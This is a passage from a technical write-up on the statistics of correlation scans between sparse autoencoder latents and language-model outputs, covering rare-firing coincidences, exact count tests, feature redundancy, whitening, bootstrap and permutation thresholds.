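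| Top eigenvalue or canonical correlation follows the Tracy–Widom law at the edge | the probability of a value beyond s falls faster than 1/s⁴ |
| Largest single correlation follows the Gumbel law | finite sixth moment, or very nearly |

The edge condition is slightly weaker than a finite fourth moment. Ding and Yang (2016) prove in *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality* that the condition is also necessary for one set of variables. If it fails, the chance of an eigenvalue well above the edge does not vanish as the sample grows. Yang (2020) proves in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors* that the same condition is sufficient for canonical correlations.

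*On Jiang's asymptotic distribution of the largest entry* (Li, Qi and Rosalsky, 2010) gives an exact condition for the Gumbel law, which requires every moment below the sixth to be finite. The number six comes from counting products. With T observations and about as many variables, the scan has about T² pairs and sums T products for each, or about T³ products in all. The largest sums that noise normally produces are of order √(T ln T), and no single product should reach that size. If the probability that a product exceeds s falls as s^(−α), the expected number of products that large is roughly T^(3 − α/2), which goes to zero as T grows only if α is above 6.

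### Why finite moments are not enough

A feature that is 1 on a share p of the tokens and 0 on the rest has, after standardization, a value of about 1/√p when it fires, a fourth moment of about 1/p and a sixth moment of about 1/p². For a feature that fires on 5 of 100,000 tokens, these moments are about 20,000 and 400 million, compared with 3 and 15 for a Gaussian variable. These moments are finite, so the theorems apply if the firing rate stays fixed while the number of tokens grows without limit, but the theorems don't guarantee anything for a sample of 100,000 tokens.

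The correlation is a sum of products, and it is close to normal only if many of the products matter. If a feature fires on f tokens and an output is 1 on k tokens, the expected number of joint firings under the independence null is

λ = fk/T.

When λ is far below one, most pairs have no joint firings and a few have one, so the distribution of r has a large spike near zero and a few isolated values far from it.

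The same problem appears in Yang's proof, which requires each standardized value, divided by √T, to be smaller than some negative power of T. For a 0/1 feature with f firings, that ratio is about 1/√f, or 0.45 for five firings, however many tokens there are. The number of firings must therefore grow with the sample. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (Heiny, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limitation for a related quantity, the largest distance between random vectors. This distance follows a Gumbel law for any fixed distribution with enough moments, but the law changes if the fourth moment grows as fast as the logarithm of the number of vectors.

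### The coincidence formula

For a 0/1 feature and a 0/1 output with j joint firings, the Pearson correlation is

r = (jT − fk) / √(f(T − f) · k(T − k)).

This is also called the phi coefficient. If f and k are both small compared with T, it simplifies to (j − λ)/√(fk). One joint firing then gives

r ≈ 1/√(fk), with probability of about fk/T.

Multiplying the squared correlation by its probability gives a variance of 1/T, the same as for Gaussian data. Here, however, all the variance comes from rare, large correlations, so a researcher who checked only the standard deviation of the chance correlations would find nothing wrong.

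Suppose a feature fires on 5 of the 100,000 tokens and an output equals 1 on 20 of them. If the two coincide on a single token, their correlation is 0.1, more than five times the pair bound. This happens by chance in about one in a thousand such pairs, but the Gaussian model gives it a probability below 10⁻²⁰⁰. If the feature and the output each fire only once, they coincide in one pair out of 100,000, and their correlation is then exactly 1.

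In a scan of 16.4 million pairs, these events are common. If every pair had f = 5 and k = 20, about 16,400 pairs would have a correlation of 0.1 or more, and about six would have two joint firings and a correlation of 0.2. The following table gives the largest number of joint firings that at least one pair should reach by chance, if all pairs had the same f and k:

| Feature firings | Output firings | Expected joint firings | Largest number by chance | Correlation |
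|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00001 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.049 |
| 600 | 600 | 3.6 | 17 | 0.022 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 90 | about 142 | 0.018 |

The corresponding Gaussian value is 0.017. The approximation is therefore still about 5% too low when 90 joint firings are expected, and nearly 25% too low when 3.6 are expected.

The problem arises only when both variables are far from Gaussian. A feature that fires once has a correlation of y/√T with any output, where y is the output's standardized value on that token. For a Gaussian logit, y rarely exceeds 5 or 6 even in a large scan, so the pair bound holds, as Zhang's theorem implies. But if the output records whether the next token is a particular word, or whether the model refused a rare kind of request, y can be in the hundreds.

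Unrelated features often have identical correlations because the formula depends only on three small counts, and a latent that fires once has the same standardized column whatever its activation value. Exact ties near the top of a ranking are therefore a warning sign. The value 0.377 recurs in the correlations Cho and colleagues published for CorrSteer.

### How often latents fire

An autoencoder's design fixes its average firing rate. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports a measured average of 0.78%, which matches a limit of 32 active latents out of 4,096. In the running example, an average of 0.6% means about 610 firings per latent.

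Firing rates vary widely between latents. In the text-to-speech model, they had a smooth, long-tailed distribution on a logarithmic scale. No latent was dead, meaning inactive for a million tokens, but a latent that wasn't dead could still be inactive throughout a sample of 100,000 tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. These take up part of the limited number of active latents, so a typical latent fires less often than average.

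Some latents respond to a single word or word fragment. According to *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), 66.5% of such latents in the first layer of GPT-2 Small correspond to tokens between the 1,000th and the 10,000th most frequent. If token frequency is inversely proportional to rank (Zipf's law), each of those tokens appears about one to nine times per 100,000 tokens, so a feature with five firings is a realistic example. An output that is 1 whenever the next token is the 440th most frequent one would fire about 20 times in the same number of tokens.

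Two features fire together even less often than either fires alone. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports how many times pairs of latents fired together in the small language model Pythia-70m. In one setting the median count was 3 and the mean was 179, so a minority of pairs accounted for most of the joint firings.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built an artificial data set of 16,384 features with firing probabilities from 40% down to 0.05%, chosen to imitate the power laws common in natural data. Even the rarest feature would fire about 50 times in 100,000 tokens, so a null simulation based on these settings would understate the problem for latents that respond to uncommon words. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also noticed that some latents they had counted as dead fired occasionally.

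More text helps, but a great deal may be needed. *MetaSAEs* (2026) measured firing rates over 35 million tokens. In that sample, the pair with 5 and 20 firings per 100,000 tokens would still have only 0.35 expected joint firings. Reaching ten would take a billion tokens. The autoencoder in *MetaSAEs* also selects the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so whether a latent fires on one token depends on the others in the batch. Because this breaks the independence between tokens, *MetaSAEs* had to set a separate, fixed firing threshold for each latent.

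### An exact test on counts

For 0/1 variables the null distribution needs no approximation. If tokens are independent and the feature is unrelated to the output, the feature's f firings are equally likely to fall on any f of the T tokens. The number of joint firings then follows the hypergeometric distribution, the law for drawing balls from an urn without replacement:

Prob(j) = C(k, j) · C(T − k, f − j) / C(T, f),

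where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up the probabilities of the observed j and all larger values gives the p-value of Fisher's exact test. The test is valid for every f and k, and a researcher needs to calculate it only once for each combination of counts.

With the Bonferroni correction, each pair in the running example needs a p-value below about 3 × 10⁻⁹. With f = 5 and k = 20, two joint firings give a correlation of 0.2 and a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁷, which isn't significant, but three joint firings are significant. If the feature and the output each fire once, even a correlation of 1 has a p-value of 10⁻⁵, so no result for that pair could be significant. The statistician Robert Tarone pointed out in 1990 that tests that can never reach the threshold don't need to be counted in the correction for multiple testing.

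The Gaussian threshold can also be too strict. If an output is 1 on half of the tokens and a feature fires on 30 tokens, all in that half, the correlation is 0.0173, below the 5% threshold of 0.0188. But the probability that all 30 firings would land in the same half by chance is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the exact test detects the link. A single correlation threshold for all pairs therefore accepts coincidences between rare events and rejects some real links between rare features and common outputs.

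The test still requires independent observations. When tokens are clustered in documents, it is safer to count the documents in which each variable fires, provided the documents are similar in length. This makes significance much harder to reach. With 200 documents, a feature and an output that fire in the same four documents and no others have a p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is not significant among 16.4 million pairs, though the p-value for five documents would be.

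### Sparse features and the noise band

The noise band for correlations among the features is less sensitive to sparsity because it requires many firings per feature but not many joint firings with a particular output. Dumitriu and Zhu (2022), in *Extreme singular values of inhomogeneous sparse random rectangular matrices*, prove that no singular value of a table of random zeros and ones falls outside the Marchenko–Pastur band if the average number of ones in each row and column grows faster than the logarithm of the table's size. Tikhomirov and Youssef (2019), in *Outliers in spectrum of sparse Wigner matrices*, find the exact threshold for symmetric matrices. Outliers appear when the average number of non-zero entries per row falls below about 2.6 times the natural logarithm of the size, which is 30 for a matrix of size 100,000. If every latent in a dictionary fired at the average rate,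 there would be about 610 firings per latent and 100 active latents per token, so sparsity would not cause outliers.

Sparsity shifts the upper edge slightly. The formula in *Local law and Tracy-Widom limit for sparse sample covariance matrices* (Hwang, Lee and Schnelli, 2018) implies that if all features have f expected firings, the edge rises by a factor of about 1 + √n/f. With 610 firings, it moves from 1.973 to 1.975, about one standard deviation of the chance variation in the top eigenvalue. With 100 firings, it moves about six standard deviations, which makes a Tracy–Widom p-value useless if the researcher ignores the shift.

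Real dictionaries contain both common and rare latents, and the rare ones cause larger errors. Two latents that each fire once, on the same token, have identical standardized columns. Together they act as a component with twice the normal variance, and the formula for spikes in the features' correlation matrix gives an eigenvalue of 2.33, clearly above the edge. If 1,000 latents fire exactly once, about five pairs will fire on the same token.

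Canonical correlations are at least as vulnerable as pairwise correlations, because the first canonical correlation is never smaller than the largest pairwise correlation. It equals 1 if even one feature and one output each fire only once, on the same input.

### Extreme activation values

A variable can also be active on most tokens but occasionally take a huge value. If a feature is a standard deviations from its mean on some token and an output is b standard deviations from its own, that token contributes ab/T to their correlation over T tokens. With 100,000 tokens, two values of 43 standard deviations on the same token add 0.018, which alone reaches the pair bound. *Some strong limit theorems for the largest entries of sample correlation matrices* requires that the product of the two largest among n values rarely reach √(n ln n). For 100,000 tokens, this threshold is 1,073, and a product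 that large on a single token would add 0.011 to the correlation.

The expected number of pairs in which a single token is enough to push the correlation above the pair bound depends on how heavy the tails are. In the running example, it is about a hundred if the probability of a value beyond s falls as 1/s³ for all features and outputs, but only about 0.1 if the probability falls as 1/s⁴. The sixth-moment condition describes the limit of very large samples, so tails somewhat heavier than it allows may have little effect on a particular scan.

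With heavy tails, the largest entries can also determine the top eigenvalue. *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices* (Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché, 2007) proves this for power-law tails with an exponent below 4. The largest eigenvalues then behave like the squares of the largest individual values, and their random variation no longer follows the Tracy–Widom law. With an exponent of 3, the largest of the 1.6 billion feature values in the running example would be about 680 standard deviations from the mean. Its square divided by T is 4.6, more than twice the upper edge of 1.97.

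In ordinary noise, the top singular vector spreads its weight over many variables. *Extreme eigenvalues of sparse, heavy tailed random matrices* (2015) shows that with heavy tails it concentrates on the position of the largest entry, and that in sparse matrices this happens even with somewhat lighter tails. A researcher could therefore mistake one feature on one token for a group of related features.

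Dividing each column by its sample standard deviation limits this effect within one set of variables, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. No standardized value can exceed √T, or 316 in the running example. *Almost sure convergence of the largest and smallest eigenvalues* (2020) shows that the extreme eigenvalues of a correlation matrix can still converge for some distributions with an infinite fourth moment. Heiny and Yao (2020), in *Limiting distributions for eigenvalues of sample correlation matrices from heavy-tailed populations*, find that if the variance is also infinite, the whole band of eigenvalues departs from the Marchenko–Pastur law despite standardization.

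Standardization doesn't protect correlations between features and outputs from extreme values. If one token supplies half the variance of a feature and half the variance of an output, it contributes 0.5 to their correlation, more than the upper edge for the best combinations of all features and outputs. To check for this, a researcher can multiply the two weighted sums behind a large singular value at each token. If one or two tokens account for most of the total, the researcher should recalculate the singular value without them. Massive activations, the very large values that a few coordinates take on certain tokens in some language models, need different treatment because they form a direction that many features share.

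### Ranks, clipping and minimum firing counts

Replacing each value by its rank removes extreme magnitudes. If there are no ties, a standardized rank is at most about 1.7, so one token can add no more than 0.00003 to a correlation in the running example. However, the scan no longer measures linear association, and it ignores how strongly a feature fires except for the order of its activations.

Converting activations to ranks helps very little for sparse latents. A latent that is zero on 99.4% of 100,000 tokens has 99,400 tied ranks, and its active tokens all have ranks close to the maximum. The ranked column is therefore almost binary, so the coincidence formula still applies.

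Clipping sets every value beyond a chosen limit equal to that limit. With a limit of 10 standard deviations for both variables, one token can contribute at most about 0.001 to the correlation. Clipping keeps more information about ordinary values than ranking does, but it weakens any real link that depends on the extremes. Clipping also has no effect on a 0/1 variable, because the column is the same as before once it is standardized again. For a latent with 600 firings, a typical active value is already about 13 standard deviations above the mean, so a limit of 10 would erase most differences between weak and strong activations. A limit based on the active values alone, such as their 99th percentile, avoids this. The researcher must choose the limit without looking at the correlations.

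A minimum firing count removes the worst coincidences, but no single minimum suits every output. If an output is 1 on half of the tokens, a feature that fires 20 times has 10 expected joint firings. If the output is 1 on only 20 tokens, a feature would have to fire on half of all tokens to reach 10. A rule based on the expected joint firings, fk/T, is therefore better than one based on f alone. Either rule discards rare latents, which may include the ones the researcher most wants to find, such as a latent that fires only on an unusual kind of dangerous request. The exact test can keep those latents in the scan, though the researcher may need to collect more text in which they fire before the test can detect anything.

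## Features and outputs that are correlated among themselves

The pair bound counts the 16,384 features and 1,000 outputs of the running example as separate variables. In a trained network, many of them partly duplicate one another. This redundancy slightly lowers the noise level for single pairs, but it can raise the noise level of the unwhitened correlation table several times.

### Sources of redundancy

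Some redundancy comes from how autoencoders learn. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation feature that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. A latent may also represent a combination such as "red triangle", which overlaps with other latents that respond to red. According to *C²R* (2026), redundant latents usually have similar decoder directions, while those of distinct latents are nearly orthogonal.

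A second source of correlation is the small number of activation dimensions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 activations, which have only 768 dimensions. Before the function σ sets most of them to zero, the latents are linear functions of those 768 numbers. A correlation matrix of 16,384 such functions has at most 768 non-zero eigenvalues, so the root-mean-square correlation between two of them is at least 0.035, which is 11 times the sampling noise of 0.0032. The function σ usually weakens these correlations and lets the latents vary in more than 768 directions, so this minimum doesn't apply to its outputs.

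The 96 autoencoders differed only in their random starting points. Many latents were stable, reappearing in almost every run, while a smaller group was unstable and reappeared in almost none. But the unstable latents of different runs spanned nearly the same subspace, with an effective dimension of about 0.6 × 768, compared with 0.8 × 768 for the stable ones. A scan with a second autoencoder could therefore pick a different latent for the same underlying link.

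Logits are redundant because a language model computes them by multiplying its final hidden state, a vector of d numbers, by a fixed matrix. They therefore always lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) states this as a theorem, and *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) discusses the same limit under its usual name, the softmax bottleneck. The smallest GPT-2 model has 50,257 logits and a d of 768, so at least 49,489 of its logits are exact linear combinations of the others. Even the 1,000 logits of the running example would have a rank of at most 768 in that model.

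Raw logits can also rise and fall together from token to token without changing any prediction, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the mean logit at each token removes this shared component.

### Massive activations

Massive activations, the huge values that a few coordinates take on certain tokens, form a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how this direction spreads over dozens of latents. They trained autoencoders on the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each autoencoder had four latents per activation dimension and kept the 64 largest latent activations for each token. In these layers, the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the activations' variance.

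An autoencoder can reconstruct this component with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other parts cancel. Both reconstruct it equally well, so each training run produces its own set of partly aligned latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active latents.

Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The dominant direction also distorted explained variance, the usual measure of an autoencoder's quality. The autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

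They did not correlate latents with outputs, but their results suggest that such a scan could count one coincidence many times. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on a token with massive activations were partly aligned with the dominant direction, so many latents activate together. If an output happens to be unusual on those tokens, dozens of latents will correlate with it, and a researcher may count each correlation as a separate finding.

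Removing the dominant direction before training largely solved the problem. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing autoencoder, a researcher can leave out every latent whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This excluded at most 4% of the latents and gave similar results. Since the rule doesn't depend on the outputs, it cannot bias a scan. Dropping the first token of each text is less reliable. It cut the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

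### The effective number of tests

Redundancy cannot raise the pair bound, because it doesn't change the expected number of false discoveries. But it can lower the bound, because copies of a feature add no extra chances of a large correlation.

Under the independence null, two chance correlations r(a,b) and r(a′,b′) are themselves correlated. Their correlation is approximately

ρx(a,a′) · ρy(b,b′),

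the correlation between the two features times the correlation between the two outputs. For two latents and the same output it is simply the correlation between the latents. The following table uses the normal approximation and the pair bound of the running example, 5.76 standard deviations:

| Correlation between two latents | Chance that the second exceeds the bound if the first does | Effective number of tests |
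|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.1% | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | about 17% | 1.83 |
| 0.99 | about 68% | 1.32 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

Two latents that have a correlation of 0.5 with each other still count as practically two tests, because when the first latent's correlation with an output is 5.76 standard deviations, the expected value for the second is only 2.88, far below the bound.

Suppose the 16,384 latents form 2,048 families of eight, with a correlation of 0.9 within each family and none between families. Each family then counts as about 5.4 tests instead of eight. This lowers the effective number of pairs from 16.4 million to 11.1 million and the pair bound from 0.0182 to 0.0180. If the latents in each family were exact copies, there would be two million effective pairs and the bound would be 0.0170. The bound would halve only if the effective number of pairs fell to 64.

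The low rank of the logits matters even less. Zhang derives an upper limit for the largest of p standard normal variables whose correlation matrix has rank d:

√(d · (1 − p^(−2/(d−1)))).

When one feature is correlated with all 50,257 GPT-2 logits, the chance correlations, divided by their standard deviation, behave like such a set with d = 768. The formula gives 4.62, compared with 4.65 for independent outputs. The two values are close because 768 dimensions have room for 50,257 directions that are mostly far apart. Real logits probably don't spread out so evenly, so their largest chance correlation may be lower. But a researcher who ignores redundancy will usually set the threshold for single pairs only a few percent too high.

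### When the maximum stops following the Gumbel law

Redundancy can also change the distribution of the largest correlation. The known theorems concern correlations within one set of p variables. Jiang and Pham study a chain in which neighbouring variables have a correlation of r, variables two steps apart have a correlation of r², and so on. If r is small, the largest correlation can come from any of the p²/2 pairs. Once r exceeds (2 − √2)√(ln p / T), it comes from one of the p − 1 neighbouring pairs. For the running example's features, this threshold is a true correlation of 0.006. The limiting distribution of the largest correlation is Gumbel on both sides of the threshold, with different constants. Exactly at the threshold, it can be the distribution of the maximum of two independent Gumbel variables.

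The Gumbel law can fail when many variables share a common component. If every pair of variables has the same correlation ρ, the limiting distribution of the largest sample correlation depends on ρ√(ln p), where p is the number of variables. The limit is Gumbel when this quantity is small, normal when it is large, and the distribution of the sum of a normal and a Gumbel variable in between. The normal part appears because the sample variance of the common component shifts every correlation in the same direction.

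Heiny and colleagues extend this result to non-Gaussian data. For small ρ, the shift has a standard deviation of about ρ√(κ − 1)/√T, where κ is the fourth moment of the standardized variables, including the common component. With ρ = 0.05, this standard deviation is 0.07 times the noise of a single correlation if the data are Gaussian, and 0.64 times that noise if the variables are active on 0.6% of tokens, which makes κ about 165. A common component confined to a few tokens, as massive activations are, therefore moves the maximum much more than a Gaussian one does.

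A feature-output scan can have a similar shift. Suppose any two features have a correlation of 0.3, and so do any two outputs. Two chance correlations with no feature or output in common then have a correlation of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. All 16.4 million correlations therefore share a random term whose standard deviation is √0.09 = 0.3 times the usual 0.0032, or about 0.00095. This is slightly more than the standard deviation of the largest correlation among independent pairs, which is about 0.0007. The maximum therefore no longer follows a Gumbel distribution, and a p-value based on that distribution would be somewhat wrong, but the Bonferroni threshold is still safe.

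Dependence limited to pairs that share a variable does much less harm. Heiny and colleagues study normal variables arranged in a triangular table, where two entries have correlation r if they share a row or column index and 0 otherwise. The largest possible r is ½. Earlier proofs covered values only up to ⅓, but Heiny and colleagues show that the maximum behaves like that of independent variables until r is extremely close to ½. The threshold for independent tests is therefore asymptotically exact for any fixed r below ½.

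### A bootstrap that keeps the features' correlations

A researcher does not need to know the effective number of tests to find the right threshold. Fan and colleagues estimate the distribution of the largest chance correlation with a multiplier bootstrap, which uses the features as they are and replaces the output with random numbers. For one output it works as follows:

1. Draw one independent standard normal number for each token.
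2. Correlate this column with every feature and record the largest absolute correlation.
3. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.
4. Use the value that 5% of the repetitions exceed as the threshold.

The random column is unrelated to the features, but the features keep their correlations with one another. If 50 latents are copies of one another, they all have the same correlation with the random column in each repetition, so they count only once.

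Fan and colleagues prove that the method is accurate in large samples if the observations are independent and neither the features nor the output has heavy tails. They also tested it on 2,000 correlated features and 400 to 1,200 observations. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the actual rate averaged between 4.4% and 5.2%.

The same method gives a threshold for the best combination of s features if step 2 searches over all sets of s features. In gene-expression data from 90 people, the LASSO, a standard selection method, chose 25 probes whose combination had a correlation of 0.92 with the target gene, which was no better than chance. A combination of three probes had a correlation of only 0.70, but it exceeded the 10% threshold of 0.69.

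The same random columns can be used for every output, since they don't depend on the output. To allow for 1,000 outputs, the researcher sets the threshold at the value that only 0.005% of the repetitions exceed, which requires a few hundred thousand repetitions. This threshold is stricter than necessary if the outputs are redundant.

The bootstrap corrects for redundancy but not for coincidences between rare events. Because the random column is Gaussian, each of its correlations follows the exact null distribution for a single pair, however rarely the feature fires. Apart from simulation error, the threshold therefore can't exceed the Bonferroni threshold, which is about 0.0187 in the running example. If a feature fires on five tokens and an output on 20, the true chance of a large correlation is much higher than the bootstrap estimates.

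### A higher edge without whitening

Redundancy has the opposite effect on the singular values of the unwhitened table. When features share a component, their weighted sum along it has a large variance, so its chance covariance with the outputs is also large. The following table gives the noise levels in the running example for several kinds of correlation among the features. The outputs are independent of the features and of one another, and all values are Gaussian.

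| Correlations among features | Pair bound | Top unwhitened singular value | Top canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0182 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Families of eight, correlation 0.9 | 0.0180 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Families of eight exact copies | 0.0170 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| One group of 65, correlation 0.5 | 0.0182 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| All pairs, correlation 0.01 | 0.0182 | 1.35 | 0.49 |

The last row shows how sensitive the unwhitened table is to weak correlations between features. A correlation of 0.01 between two features is negligible by itself, but if all 16,384 features share it, the variance of their leading combination is 165 instead of 1. All the outputs together have a chance correlation of about √(M/T) = 0.1 with this combination. Multiplying by the standard deviation, √165, gives about 1.28, and the other features raise it to 1.35. A researcher who compared 1.35 with the edge of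 0.51 would report a strong link where there is none. The row with 65 features represents a group about as large as the set of tiles Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2, but its correlation of 0.5 is an assumption.

Of the cases in the table, only exact copies change the canonical correlations. Whitening has to discard the duplicate directions, which leaves 2,048 features and lowers the edge to 0.24. In the other cases, the features still span 16,384 dimensions, so the edge stays at 0.49.

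Treating low-rank outputs as separate variables can make the estimated edge too high or too low. Suppose the researcher scans all 50,257 GPT-2 logits instead of 1,000. Counting each logit as a separate variable gives an edge of 0.93 with whitening and 1.24 without it. But the logits span only 768 dimensions, so the correct edge with whitening is 0.48. Without whitening, it is about 4.0 even if the logits' variance is spread evenly over those dimensions.

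### Near-zero directions in the inflation data

Whitening makes the edge independent of the correlations within each set, but it also amplifies directions in which the variables hardly vary. The noise this adds matters in the inflation data of Bouchaud and colleagues, where both sets were highly redundant. The largest eigenvalue of the 76 indicators' correlation matrix was about 15, compared with a Marchenko–Pastur upper edge of 2.36 for uncorrelated variables. For the price indexes it was 6.2, compared with an upper edge of 1.86. Many eigenvalues of the indicators' matrix were also far below the lower edge of 0.215. They belonged to combinations such as the difference between two nearly identical indicators.

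With all the variables included, the canonical correlations between prices and the previous month's indicators were indistinguishable from noise. Bouchaud and colleagues then dropped every combination with an eigenvalue below about 0.1 from both sets, which left 50 combinations of indicators and 16 of price indexes. The top canonical correlation was then 0.81, far above the new edge of 0.642. The corresponding combination of indicators consisted mainly of oil prices and energy production and predicted the price indexes that include energy.

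Dropping combinations can't raise a canonical correlation, because the fit could already use the remaining ones. The top correlation with all the variables was therefore at least 0.81. The edge was then about 0.80, so chance alone could have produced 0.81. The link became visible because the noise level fell, while the observed correlation stayed the same or decreased.

The same step can remove part of a real link. For prices and indicators from the same month, the top value fell from 0.87 to 0.73 because some of the correlation came from the discarded combinations, but it stayed above the edge.

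### Choosing the cut-off

Bouchaud and colleagues set their cut-off at half the lower Marchenko–Pastur edge of the indicators. An eigenvalue below the edge indicates redundancy, because noise alone would not make the variance of any combination of uncorrelated variables that small. The factor of one half is a rule of thumb, and they report that the exact cut-off made little difference as long as it removed the very small eigenvalues.

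In the running example, the lower edge is 0.35, so the same rule would drop combinations with a variance below 0.18. For the families of eight latents correlated at 0.9, this would remove almost all the within-family directions and lower the canonical edge from 0.49 to about 0.25.

A researcher can look at the correlations within each set before choosing the cut-off, because under the Gaussian null these contain no information about chance correlations between the sets. The edge then depends only on how many combinations remain. But if the researcher tries several cut-offs and reports the one with the clearest link, the published threshold is too low. With ten cut-offs and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false discovery could be as high as 50%, though it is probably lower because neighbouring cut-offs retain mostly the same combinations. Dividing the 5% error rate by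 the number of cut-offs keeps the overall chance of a false discovery at or below 5%.

In a large sample this correction costs very little. For ten cut-offs, it raises the running example's 5% threshold only from 0.4946 to 0.4953.

How the researchers chose the cut-off matters more for the inflation data. The largest canonical correlation, 0.81, would easily exceed the significance threshold, but Bouchaud and colleagues also mention a possible second link, with a canonical correlation of 0.66. If the months are independent and the data are Gaussian, Johnstone's approximation gives a 5% threshold of 0.65 for the second value. The second link is therefore just significant if the researchers fixed the cut-off in advance. If they had chosen it from ten candidates, the threshold would be 0.67 and the link would not be significant.

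## Thresholds from shuffled and simulated data

Dependent tokens, rare firings and redundant features each change the null bounds in a different way, and a real scan usually has all three. A researcher can break the link between features and outputs in the actual data and measure the correlations that remain, instead of looking for a formula that covers the combination.

The idea goes back to R. A. Fisher, who in 1935 described a colleague who claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. As Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024) recount in *Randomization Inference*, there are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so a taster who is guessing gets them all right with probability 1/70. This calculation does not require assuming a normal distribution.

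### Shuffling the rows

For a scan of single pairs, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute all N × M correlations and record the largest absolute value.
2. Put the rows of Y in a random order and leave X as it is. Each row moves as a whole, so all the outputs of a token stay together.
3. Recompute all the correlations and record the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 shuffled maxima.
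5. Use the 50th largest of them as the 5% threshold.

The p-value of the whole scan is (1 + the number of shuffled maxima at least as large as the original maximum) / 1,000. The 1 counts the original order as one of the arrangements. Without it, the p-value could be zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

The test is exact if the tokens are exchangeable under the null, meaning that reordering the rows of Y doesn't change the joint distribution of X and Y. The original order is then another random arrangement, so its maximum is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. Independent tokens satisfy this condition, but only the rows of X or the rows of Y have to be exchangeable, not both.

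Shuffling preserves the correlations among the features, the correlations among the outputs, every firing rate and every extreme value. The number of joint firings follows the same distribution as in Fisher's exact test, so shuffling reproduces the coincidences between rare events that the Gaussian bootstrap of Fan and colleagues misses.

Moving whole rows is essential for the unwhitened table. In the example of 1,000 copied outputs, if each output column were shuffled separately, the copies would no longer match and the noise level would come out at about 0.51 instead of 12.8.

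### Rare pairs and the choice of statistic

The largest correlation can be a poor statistic when some variables rarely fire. Suppose 1,000 latents and 100 outputs each fire exactly once in 100,000 tokens. In about 63% of shuffles, at least one latent fires on the same token as an output, which gives that pair a correlation of 1. The 5% threshold is then 1, so no pair can exceed it.

Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's 1993 procedure avoids this by recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) prove in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* that in very large scans, no other single p-value threshold with the same error rate has noticeably more power, if the tests form many independent blocks and few of the null hypotheses are false. For features and outputs that are 0 or 1, the p-values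 can come from Fisher's exact test. Two variables that each fire only once, and do so together, then have a p-value of 10⁻⁵ and no longer dominate the scan.

Shuffling tests independence, which is a stronger hypothesis than zero correlation. Suppose a feature and an output both have nine times as much variance on the same 10% of tokens as on the rest, but their signs are unrelated. Their true correlation is zero, yet by the formula in Ritzwoller and colleagues' review, their sample correlation has 1.67 times the standard deviation it would have under independence. Shuffling underestimates this noise because it breaks up the shared high-variance tokens. If all pairs in the running example behaved this way, about 6,000 would exceed the shuffled threshold.

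Ritzwoller and colleagues recommend dividing each correlation by an estimate of its standard deviation, which here is √(average of x²y²) / √T. The estimate is unreliable for pairs that fire together only a few times, so this correction works better for common features than for rare ones.

### The cost for 16.4 million pairs

One scan of the running example takes 2 × T × N × M, or about 3.3 × 10¹², additions and multiplications. At 10¹³ operations per second, a modest rate for a GPU, 1,000 scans take less than six minutes. Only about 100 latents are active on each token, so skipping the zeros reduces the arithmetic by a factor of about 160. The researcher has to store only one number per shuffle.

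Testing each pair against its own shuffled values would take about 330 million shuffles, because with a Bonferroni correction each p-value would have to be below 3 × 10⁻⁹. Testing the maximum takes only 999 because it combines all the pairs into a single test.

### Shuffling documents

When both features and outputs persist from token to token, shuffling single rows makes the threshold too low. In the example with 200 documents, the threshold would be about 0.019 instead of above 0.12.

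The remedy is to shuffle whole documents and keep the order of the tokens inside them. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) state in *Multi-level block permutation* that blocks of data can be exchanged only if they have the same size and internal covariance structure. For text, this means cutting documents to equal length and exchanging only documents of the same kind, for example court judgments with court judgments if the two sides of the scan differ systematically between sources.

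*Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes shuffling whole blocks from shuffling within each block. Shuffling tokens only within their own documents leaves the document averages unchanged, so it tests for links within documents. It still requires the tokens in a document to be exchangeable, which neighbouring tokens usually are not.

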